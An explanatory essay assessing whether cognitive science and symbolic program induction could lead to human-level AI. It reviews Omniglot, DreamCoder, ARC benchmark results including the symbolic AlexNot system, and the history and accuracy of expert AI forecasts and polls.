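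In 2015, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum used handwriting to compare people with machines in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. They collected 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems. In the main test, a participant saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 handwritten ones, so guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

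Their system, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents a character as a small program for drawing it. The program specifies the strokes, the small pen movements within each stroke, and where each stroke starts. When BPL sees a new character, it searches for drawing programs that could have produced the image. It then checks how well those programs could have produced each of the 20 candidates, allowing for natural variation in handwriting.

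| Learner | Errors after practice with 30 alphabets | Errors after practice with 5 |
|---|---|---|
| People (no special practice) | 4.5% | |
| BPL | 3.3% | About 4% |
| Network optimized for comparing images | 8.0% | Not tested |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 13.5% | About 23% |

BPL's lead over people means little, because the participants answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. Its lead over the networks was large, especially after little practice. BPL's errors rose to 14.0% when Lake and colleagues stopped it from building characters out of several strokes, and to 11.0% when they removed what it had learned from other alphabets about how handwriting varies.

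BPL could also draw new examples of a character. Judges who tried to tell these from human drawings were right 52% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. They did no better when people and BPL invented new characters in the style of a given alphabet.

The comparison with the networks was not quite even, though. BPL was trained on recordings of people's pen movements as well as on images, while the networks had only the images. BPL could learn a new letter from one example, but its designers had also built in the knowledge that characters consist of pen strokes, which begin when the pen touches the paper and end when it lifts.

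*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed later work and reported that one network had reduced its error rate to 1.5%. Its developers had quadrupled the number of training characters by adding rotated copies, and had also trained it on distorted images. A different network had an error rate of 13.7% without the extra characters, and about 30% when trained on only five alphabets. More data can evidently replace some built-in knowledge, as Sutton would expect, but most people know only one or two alphabets and do not need the extra data. Lake and colleagues described BPL's built-in assumptions as "controversial but so far necessary" for learning from so little.

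### What children start with

Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman developed a general argument from such results in *Building machines that learn and think like people* (2017). One of their examples was the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. DeepMind's network practiced for the equivalent of more than 900 hours and scored less than a tenth of what a person scored after about two hours. A person can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as losing as fast as possible, but the network would have needed retraining.

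Lake and colleagues attributed the difference to what they called "start-up software". Infants expect objects to persist and move along continuous paths, and they expect people to have goals. Older children and adults build on this by modeling cause and effect, combining old ideas into new ones, and using what they learned from one task to learn the next. Lake and colleagues wanted machines to have the same ingredients. They did not insist that the ingredients were inborn, and they thought neural networks could provide some of them.

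The journal published 27 replies. Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind agreed with much of the list, but wanted machines to build their own models of the world with as little hand-engineering as possible. They pointed out that nobody has a ready-made model for most of real life. Steven Hansen, James McClelland and colleagues argued that networks could learn to use earlier knowledge without having it built in as symbolic parts. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus objected instead that a model of how things are produced is only a small part of what people know, and that people often reason well when they know far too little to run a simulation.

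Botvinick's objection seems to me the hardest to answer. A programmer can describe how a pen makes a letter in a few pages, but nobody can do the same for how a family makes a decision. Even if the psychology is right about what children know, an engineer may still not know how to write that knowledge as a program.

### A library that grows

BPL always described characters with the same kinds of parts. DreamCoder, a program that Kevin Ellis, Tenenbaum and colleagues first described in 2020, adds to its own vocabulary. It repeats three steps:

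1. It tries to solve a set of small problems by writing programs, while a neural network suggests which operations to try first.
2. It looks for pieces that recur in its solutions and stores the most useful ones as new operations.
3. It trains the network on the problems it has solved and on "dreams", which are problems it makes up by running random programs from its library.

The second step applies the same preference for short descriptions to the library. Suppose four solutions each contain the same 30-bit routine, for a total of 120 bits. Storing the routine once and referring to it by a 5-bit name takes 30 + 4 × 5 = 50 bits, so DreamCoder would add it to the library. If only one solution used the routine, storing it separately would raise the total from 30 bits to 35, and DreamCoder would leave it out.

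In one experiment, DreamCoder learned an operation that finds the largest number in a list. It used this to build another that finds the *n*th largest, and could then sort a list by finding the *n*th largest number for each *n* in turn. Written using only the operations DreamCoder started with, the sorting program needs 32 function calls. Ellis and colleagues estimated that blind search would take more than 10^72 years to find that version.

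DreamCoder partly answers the question Newell and Simon left open of how a machine can find a new way to describe a problem. Its new operations turn long programs into short ones, much as describing the chessboard by color makes a long search unnecessary. However, people chose its first operations and its set of problems. It could learn to sort because that set also contained easier problems whose solutions helped with sorting. DreamCoder also relies on a neural network to guide its search, so its success is partly a success of the neurosymbolic approach.

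### The ARC puzzles

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles very well suited to program induction. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, usually three. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The solver has two attempts and must get every cell right.

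In a simple puzzle, each input might contain several shapes and each output only the largest. A program could solve it by finding the objects, choosing the largest and cutting it out. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can write the rules in advance. But the rules use only "core knowledge", such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which children acquire before about age four.

The scores are easy to misread because they come from several sets of puzzles. Anyone can study the public evaluation set. The organizers use a semi-private set for leaderboards. They haven't published it, but they have run commercial models on it over the internet, so some of it may have leaked. Scores on the private set determine the final ranking in contests on the website Kaggle, where programs run offline with limited computing power.

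*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 82 approaches. Most of those that reported both public and private scores did 10 to 20 percentage points worse on the private puzzles. Systems tested on fewer than 100 puzzles averaged 65.6%, while systems tested on more averaged 38.8%, which suggests that some researchers had chosen favorable samples.

Symbolic methods were ahead at first. Vahdati and colleagues found no approach from 2019 to 2023 that reached 20%. The best ones searched for programs in languages that people had designed for the puzzles, while neural networks rarely got above 5%.

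In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had the language model GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, test them on the examples and revise the most promising. This solved 50% of the public-set puzzles Greenblatt tried. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that the method could not run on the private set, because it needed internet access and more than the permitted 12 hours. The leading contest entries that year instead used test-time training, which briefly retrains a network on the examples in each new puzzle.

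A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025, and scores fell sharply. OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on the first version. On the new one it scored 3%, while ordinary people averaged 60% (Bouchard, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*). The two o3 results came from different settings, and the earlier one cost about $4,500 per puzzle, but the drop was still severe.

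| Period | System | Method | Puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | Best approaches | Mostly symbolic search | ARC-AGI-1, various sets | Under 20% |
| 2024 | Greenblatt's system | Language model writes programs | ARC-AGI-1, public | 50% |
| 2024 | MindsAI | Test-time training | ARC-AGI-1, private | 55.5% |
| 2024 | o3 | Language model that reasons at length | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 87.5% |
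| 2025 | o3, medium setting | Language model that reasons at length | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 3% |
| 2025 | NVARC | Synthetic puzzles and test-time training | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% |
| 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Language model that reasons at length | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 84.6% |
| 2026 | AlexNot | Symbolic search, no neural network | ARC-AGI-2, public | 13.33% |
| 2026 | AlexNot with NVARC | Both methods | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 31.53% |

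Writing explicit programs was difficult under contest conditions. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* describes three months of work that reached 1.67% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set. *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge* (Barbadillo, 2025) combined program search with a neural guide that learned during the search. This combination beat search alone for the same number of attempts but solved none of the private puzzles.

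### AlexNot

Against that background, AlexNot is a surprisingly good result for symbolic AI. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger tested how far a program could get without any neural network. The three principles in the title come from cognitive science, and each corresponds to part of the program.

AlexNot searches for the program that gives the shortest total description of a puzzle, counting both the program and its errors. Its evolutionary search repeatedly alters candidate programs and favors the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers, built around core knowledge, guide the search. AlexNot keeps several possible answers with rough probabilities, and a person can read every step of its reasoning.

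It scored 13.33% on the public set, equivalent to solving 16 of the 120 puzzles. Each puzzle took 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. NVARC, the winning neural entry of 2025, cost about $0.20 per puzzle, over 5,000 times as much.

Case and Danger are too generous in calling AlexNot's score "on par" with the top three private scores of 2025, which were 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%. AlexNot only just beats the third, and its score comes from puzzles its designers could study. It has no trained connections that could memorize answers, but its designers could still have chosen concepts that happen to suit the puzzles they had seen. If AlexNot lost the usual 10 to 20 points on private puzzles, its score would be close to zero.

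The combined score of 31.53% is better evidence because it comes from hidden puzzles. AlexNot can finish all 240 semi-private and private puzzles in under five minutes, which leaves nearly all the permitted time for NVARC. According to NVIDIA, NVARC's developers used large models to generate practice puzzles in advance, then trained smaller models that could adapt to each new puzzle during the contest. The two methods differ so much that each probably solves some puzzles the other doesn't. However, subtracting NVARC's 24.03% from the combined score wouldn't give the true gain, because NVARC's score came from the private set and the combined score came from the semi-private leaderboard. A fair measurement would run NVARC with and without AlexNot on the same puzzles.

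Case and Danger also tested the three principles with ablations, versions of their system with parts removed or changed. This is the right kind of test because the overall score cannot separate the psychology's contribution from that of a fast search. In another extension, they used the method to recover known equations in physics, biology and business from small amounts of noisy data. The method therefore works beyond colored grids, though equations are also compact answers whose errors are easy to measure.

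They say they do not want the field to "return to pure-symbolic AI". They present AlexNot as a proof of concept for hybrids that are cheaper and easier to inspect. They also acknowledge that Claude helped with its code and research.

AlexNot scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 than three small neural networks, although the sets of puzzles may differ. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million adjustable numbers, scored 8%. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports 7% for a small transformer trained from scratch. CompressARC scored 4% after training only on the puzzle it was solving, by looking for a short description of that puzzle in its connections. Symbolic search therefore looks competitive with neural networks when both have very little computing power and data. CompressARC also shows that a system can prefer short explanations without using symbols.

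### Language models catch up with people

Large language models can score much higher. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, which is far above AlexNot's score and above the average person's 60%. But it costs $13.62 per puzzle, nearly 400,000 times as much as AlexNot.

Chollet and colleagues suspect that such scores partly reflect knowledge. Models may have trained on so much similar material that the kind of problem is familiar, even if the exact puzzles are new. This worry is reasonable for ARC-AGI-2, whose format had been public for years, but less convincing for ARC-AGI-3, whose games require a player to discover both the rules and the goal.

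When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the basic harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its private reasoning. ARC Prize reports that the model, using the second harness and its highest reasoning setting, needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. Case and Danger have so far published only design sketches for a version of AlexNot that would play these games.

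Astra's result shows that a machine can now learn an unfamiliar game from less experience of it than a person needs, which resolves part of the complaint about Frostbite. The complaint about total experience remains, because Astra first trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

In another test, Astra could run code. It began one maze game by writing a program to find routes, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting where patrols would go. It checked the programs' predictions against what happened. This is very close to program induction, except that a trained network did most of the work for which Case and Danger used evolutionary search and hand-written hints.

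### Longer programs and missing concepts

Combinatorial explosion limits program induction just as it limited Cyc, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible programs. At a million programs a second, a computer needs about one second to test every 20-bit program but more than 36,000 years to test every 60-bit program.

The same problem appears in ARC. A language with 100 operations has 100 possible one-step programs, 10,000 with two steps and a million with three. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that the average rule has 1.3 steps in ARC-AGI-1 and 2.7 in ARC-AGI-2. They found that search without good guidance rarely exceeded 30% even on the first version, while guided systems reached 72 to 80%.

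Adding computing power deepens a program search only slowly. If AlexNot had as much money per puzzle as Gemini 3 Deep Think, an exhaustive search over 100 operations could go fewer than three steps deeper. AlexNot's evolutionary search might do better because it isn't exhaustive, but it would still need good guidance about which programs to try.

Breaking a rule into parts would help much more. There are a trillion possible six-step programs over 100 operations. If a solver could check the first three steps separately from the last three, it would need to try at most two million programs. People seem to do something like this. But ARC's examples show only the input and the final output, so the solver has to guess what the result should look like after three steps.

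The starting concepts matter for the same reason. If a language already has an operation for finding objects, "keep the largest shape" takes three steps. Without one, the program has to work out which cells touch, group them and count the cells in each group, which could take dozens of steps. Any general programming language can express the rule, but the search may never reach a program that long.

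ARC gives program induction an unusual advantage because its designers restricted the rules to a short list of concepts from child psychology. Psychologists have no comparable list for tax law or cooking. Even with this list, choosing useful operations is hard. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* describes a solver with its own language for objects and a design inspired by psychological theories of fast and slow thinking. It solved 13.5% of ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles but only 3.5% of the evaluation puzzles.

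Language models can supply concepts that nobody has listed. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026) describes a method in which models write programs and improve them over many rounds. The method scored 34% on ARC-AGI-2 with models anyone can download and 95% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its success depended heavily on the model. The answers are still programs that a person can read and a computer can check, but most of the knowledge needed to find them came from the models' training on text and code.

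## What past failures, predictions and polls say about the chances

Symbolic programs have not reached general intelligence, whether people wrote their knowledge by hand or the programs searched for it themselves. That doesn't prove they never will, since neural networks also disappointed people from Rosenblatt's Perceptron in 1958 until about 2012. But the claim that cognitive science and symbolic AI will *probably* lead to human-level AI is similar to forecasts experts have been making since the 1950s.

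### Forecasts with dates

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | A computer will prove an important new theorem | 1967 | A symbolic program solved the Robbins problem, open since the 1930s, in 1996 |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines will be able to do any work a person can do | 1985 | Not yet |
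| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | People will have largely solved the problem of creating AI "within a generation" | About 1990 | They had not |
| Minsky, 1970, quoted in *Life* magazine | A machine will have an average person's general intelligence | 1973–1978 | It did not |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Neuroscientists will know enough about how the brain works for programmers to use its basic principles | About 2012 | They did not |

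Minsky, a founder of AI at MIT, later disputed the magazine's quotation. Bostrom called his own estimate "a wild guess".

Symbolic AI produced the chess champion and the theorem that Simon and Newell predicted in 1957, but about thirty years late. Both tasks have exact rules. Forecasts that machines would do everything people can do were much less accurate. Simon and Newell's most accurate forecast, also from 1957, was that most theories in psychology would soon take the form of computer programs or statements about programs. By the end of the 1960s, this was roughly true among psychologists who studied thinking.

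The forecasters also tended to pick the wrong method. Newell and Simon had not expected the winning chess program to rely on brute-force search. Bostrom wrote that backpropagation "doesn't scale well" beyond a few thousand neurons. He thought Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together, might do better. In 2012, the year his guess was due to come true, researchers used backpropagation to train AlexNet, a network of roughly 650,000 neurons.

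Less famous researchers were more cautious. In about 1972, Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when a machine would show adult human intelligence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports that 1% chose 10 years, 17% chose 20, and 44% chose 50 or more. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of voters thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never".

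People at the 2006 conference also voted on when humans would understand the brain's "mental steps" well enough to simulate human thought, a question closer to the present claim. Only 6% thought humans already did, and 21% thought they never would. Few attendees, then, believed that fifty years of cognitive science had already supplied what a programmer would need.

### Was early AI only short of computing power?

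Bostrom argued that AI could not have succeeded in the 1970s or 1980s, because the computers were far too slow. He relied partly on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the retina with computer programs that find edges in images. Moravec scaled up the computing those programs needed and estimated that the whole brain performs about 10^14 operations a second. Bostrom reached a higher figure by counting signals between neurons:

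10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17

Moravec rounded this to 10^17. For several decades, AI researchers had worked with machines that ran about 10^6 instructions a second. Moravec explained that computers had become cheaper but research budgets had shrunk just as fast, so researchers went from using $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. He estimated that they needed 100 million times as much computing power as they had.

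If this is right, the early failures say little about whether the ideas were sound. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that symbolic AI can work at all. If a sound approach would have had a 50% chance of succeeding by now, its failure should lower that estimate to a third:

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.33

If slow computers meant that even a sound approach had only a 10% chance, the estimate falls just to 47%:

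(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 0.47

These starting numbers are invented, but they show why the argument about hardware matters.

Computers have since become fast enough to test it. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure in 2005. Bostrom noted in 2005 and again in 2008 that no great breakthrough had followed. But he had allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such power, and during that time neural networks began to succeed. Their training method dated from the 1980s but had needed more data and faster chips, so his defense works well for neural networks.

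It works much less well for symbolic AI. A leading graphics chip of 2022 could do about 10^15 simple operations a second, a billion times as many as the old machines. But if a program can choose among 20 rules at each step, a billion times the speed lets it search only about seven steps further. Searching further helped greatly in chess, but it does not help anyone write down common sense. Soar already had more speed and storage than it needed.

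McCarthy, by contrast, thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough. If he was right, slow computers were never the reason symbolic AI failed, and even on Bostrom's view they stopped being a good excuse about ten years ago. Bostrom put his hopes in machines that learn as children do, not in hand-written knowledge, and he doubted that a project like Cyc would persuade skeptics.

### Did symbolic AI get enough money?

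Symbolic AI has never had anything like the money that language models now attract. Cyc cost about $200 million over several decades. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026. At that rate, they take in Cyc's entire cost in less than a day, though revenue isn't the same as research spending.

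Symbolic AI was the leading approach for about thirty years and had priority for the field's money and talent. The US military's Strategic Computing program alone spent about $1 billion in the decade from 1983, a good part of it on symbolic methods. Neural networks produced strong results without large budgets. AlexNet trained on two graphics cards in about a week, and the big investments came after people saw that such networks kept improving with more data and computing power.

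Symbolic AI has not had a comparable result. AlexNot needs very little computing power to run, but nobody has shown that its scores keep rising as it gets more. This record is part of the reason symbolic AI has received little investment, so the lack of investment only partly excuses the record. Nobody has yet tested a logic program with a really large budget and a language model to write its knowledge.

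### The poll of 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom polled experts on the "research approaches that might contribute the most" to developing high-level machine intelligence. They defined this as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as "a typical human". Respondents could choose as many of the 17 answers as they liked.

| Answer | Chosen by |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
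| Algorithms that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods completely unknown at the time | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

Cognitive science came first, but this is limited support for the claim, because respondents chose between four and five answers on average and a field might contribute without being enough. The claim also requires symbolic AI, and only 21.3% chose logic-based systems, so at most 21.3% can have chosen both. Some of those who chose cognitive science may have been thinking of neural networks, which psychologists had revived in the 1980s.

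The poll reached 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied:

- 43 of 88 participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Dreyfus was a main speaker
- 72 of 111 participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI
- 26 of about 250 members of the Greek AI association
- 29 of the 100 most cited authors in AI

The first two groups, who gave about two-thirds of the replies, had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organized or hosted. The groups mostly agreed about methods, but 46% of the AGI group chose whole brain emulation, compared with none of the most cited authors.

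The website of the 2011 PT-AI conference lists the respondents' main fields: 107 were in computer science, 20 in philosophy, 14 in psychology or cognitive science, and 3 in biology or neuroscience. About 81 people chose cognitive science, so most were recommending a field other than their own. The low score for brain emulation is harder to interpret because almost no one who works in brain research took part.

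Müller and Bostrom attached little importance to the list of answers. They included the question mainly to make people think about what human-level AI involves before estimating when it would arrive. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Estimates did not differ noticeably according to which method people favored.

Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, which the experts ranked fourth to sixth, turned out to be the main ingredients of language models. Many of the experts foresaw that these would matter, but placed them below cognitive science and cognitive architectures, which have contributed much less to the advances since.

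### The AAAI survey of 2025

By March 2025, after several years of language models, most experts still doubted that scale would be enough. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. About two-thirds worked at universities, a fifth worked in company research, and a fifth were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought scaling up existing approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

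The survey also asked for the minimum share of symbolic techniques needed for human-level reasoning. In response, 61.8% said at least half, and 24.8% said three-quarters or more. But only slightly more than 55% of respondents answered the questions about reasoning, and most of those worked on related subjects. If the 61.8% refers to that group, it represents about a third of all respondents.

It is also unclear what "half symbolic" means. AlphaGeometry is more than half symbolic if measured by problems solved, because its symbolic engine alone solved more than half as many as the full program. But almost all of its stored numbers belong to a neural network. The respondents didn't seem to have strict logic in mind, since only 23.7% thought a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning. Most (76.9%) considered it very important to combine learning with reasoning. That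 favors neurosymbolic AI, but offers very little support for the view that symbolic methods are enough.

Four months later, language models reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad without a formal proof checker. This makes the 61.8% look doubtful, at least for mathematical reasoning. It doesn't refute the 76%, because no one has yet built AGI by scaling or any other means.

Newer polls mostly ask about dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a poll from April and May 2026 that used a demanding definition of AGI. The system must outperform all but the top 10% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming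 that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected it by 2047.

### How accurate are experts?

Müller and Bostrom warned that AI forecasts are often inaccurate and tend to fall about 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. Their own poll and later ones fit this pattern fairly well. Their median date was about 28 years away, while a 2023 survey's date of 2047 and the 2026 panel's date of 2050 were each 24 years away. The definitions differ, but it is odd that AGI seems no closer after three years of rapid progress.

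Small changes in a survey's timing or wording also change the answers a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the 2023 date was 13 years earlier than the one from a similar 2022 survey. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, instead of every task, and the median answer was 2116. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close.

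Forecasts of specific achievements are easier to score, and recent ones have mostly given dates that were too late. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a more optimistic forecast, with the median expert giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. In November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge and Claude's proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus had called an earlier prediction of such a success "pure fantasy".

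Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued that AGI would come early, so he may have been quicker to notice forecasts that were too slow. But he also scored his own forecasts, which had given AI only a 7% chance of this kind of mathematical success by the end of 2027. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

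One group of forecasters did better at predicting test scores. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says their combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior people in AI, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030. Their accuracy on benchmarks is some evidence for short timelines, but predicting next year's test scores is much easier than predicting when a machine will be able to do everything.

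80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and considers none especially reliable. Forecasts about methods probably deserve even less weight than forecasts about dates, because people have often predicted an achievement correctly but expected it to come from the wrong approach. The poll results are therefore weak evidence for the claim (47.9% chose cognitive science) and against its main rival, scaling (76% doubted it).

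The direction of the surprises is more informative. For the past few years trained networks have usually done better than experts expected, whereas Simon's programs and Cyc fell far short of their builders' forecasts. This makes it more likely that a route other than cognitive science and symbolic AI will reach human-level AI first. But in the late 1950s symbolic AI kept surprising people, and Simon wrongly assumed that the surprises would continue.
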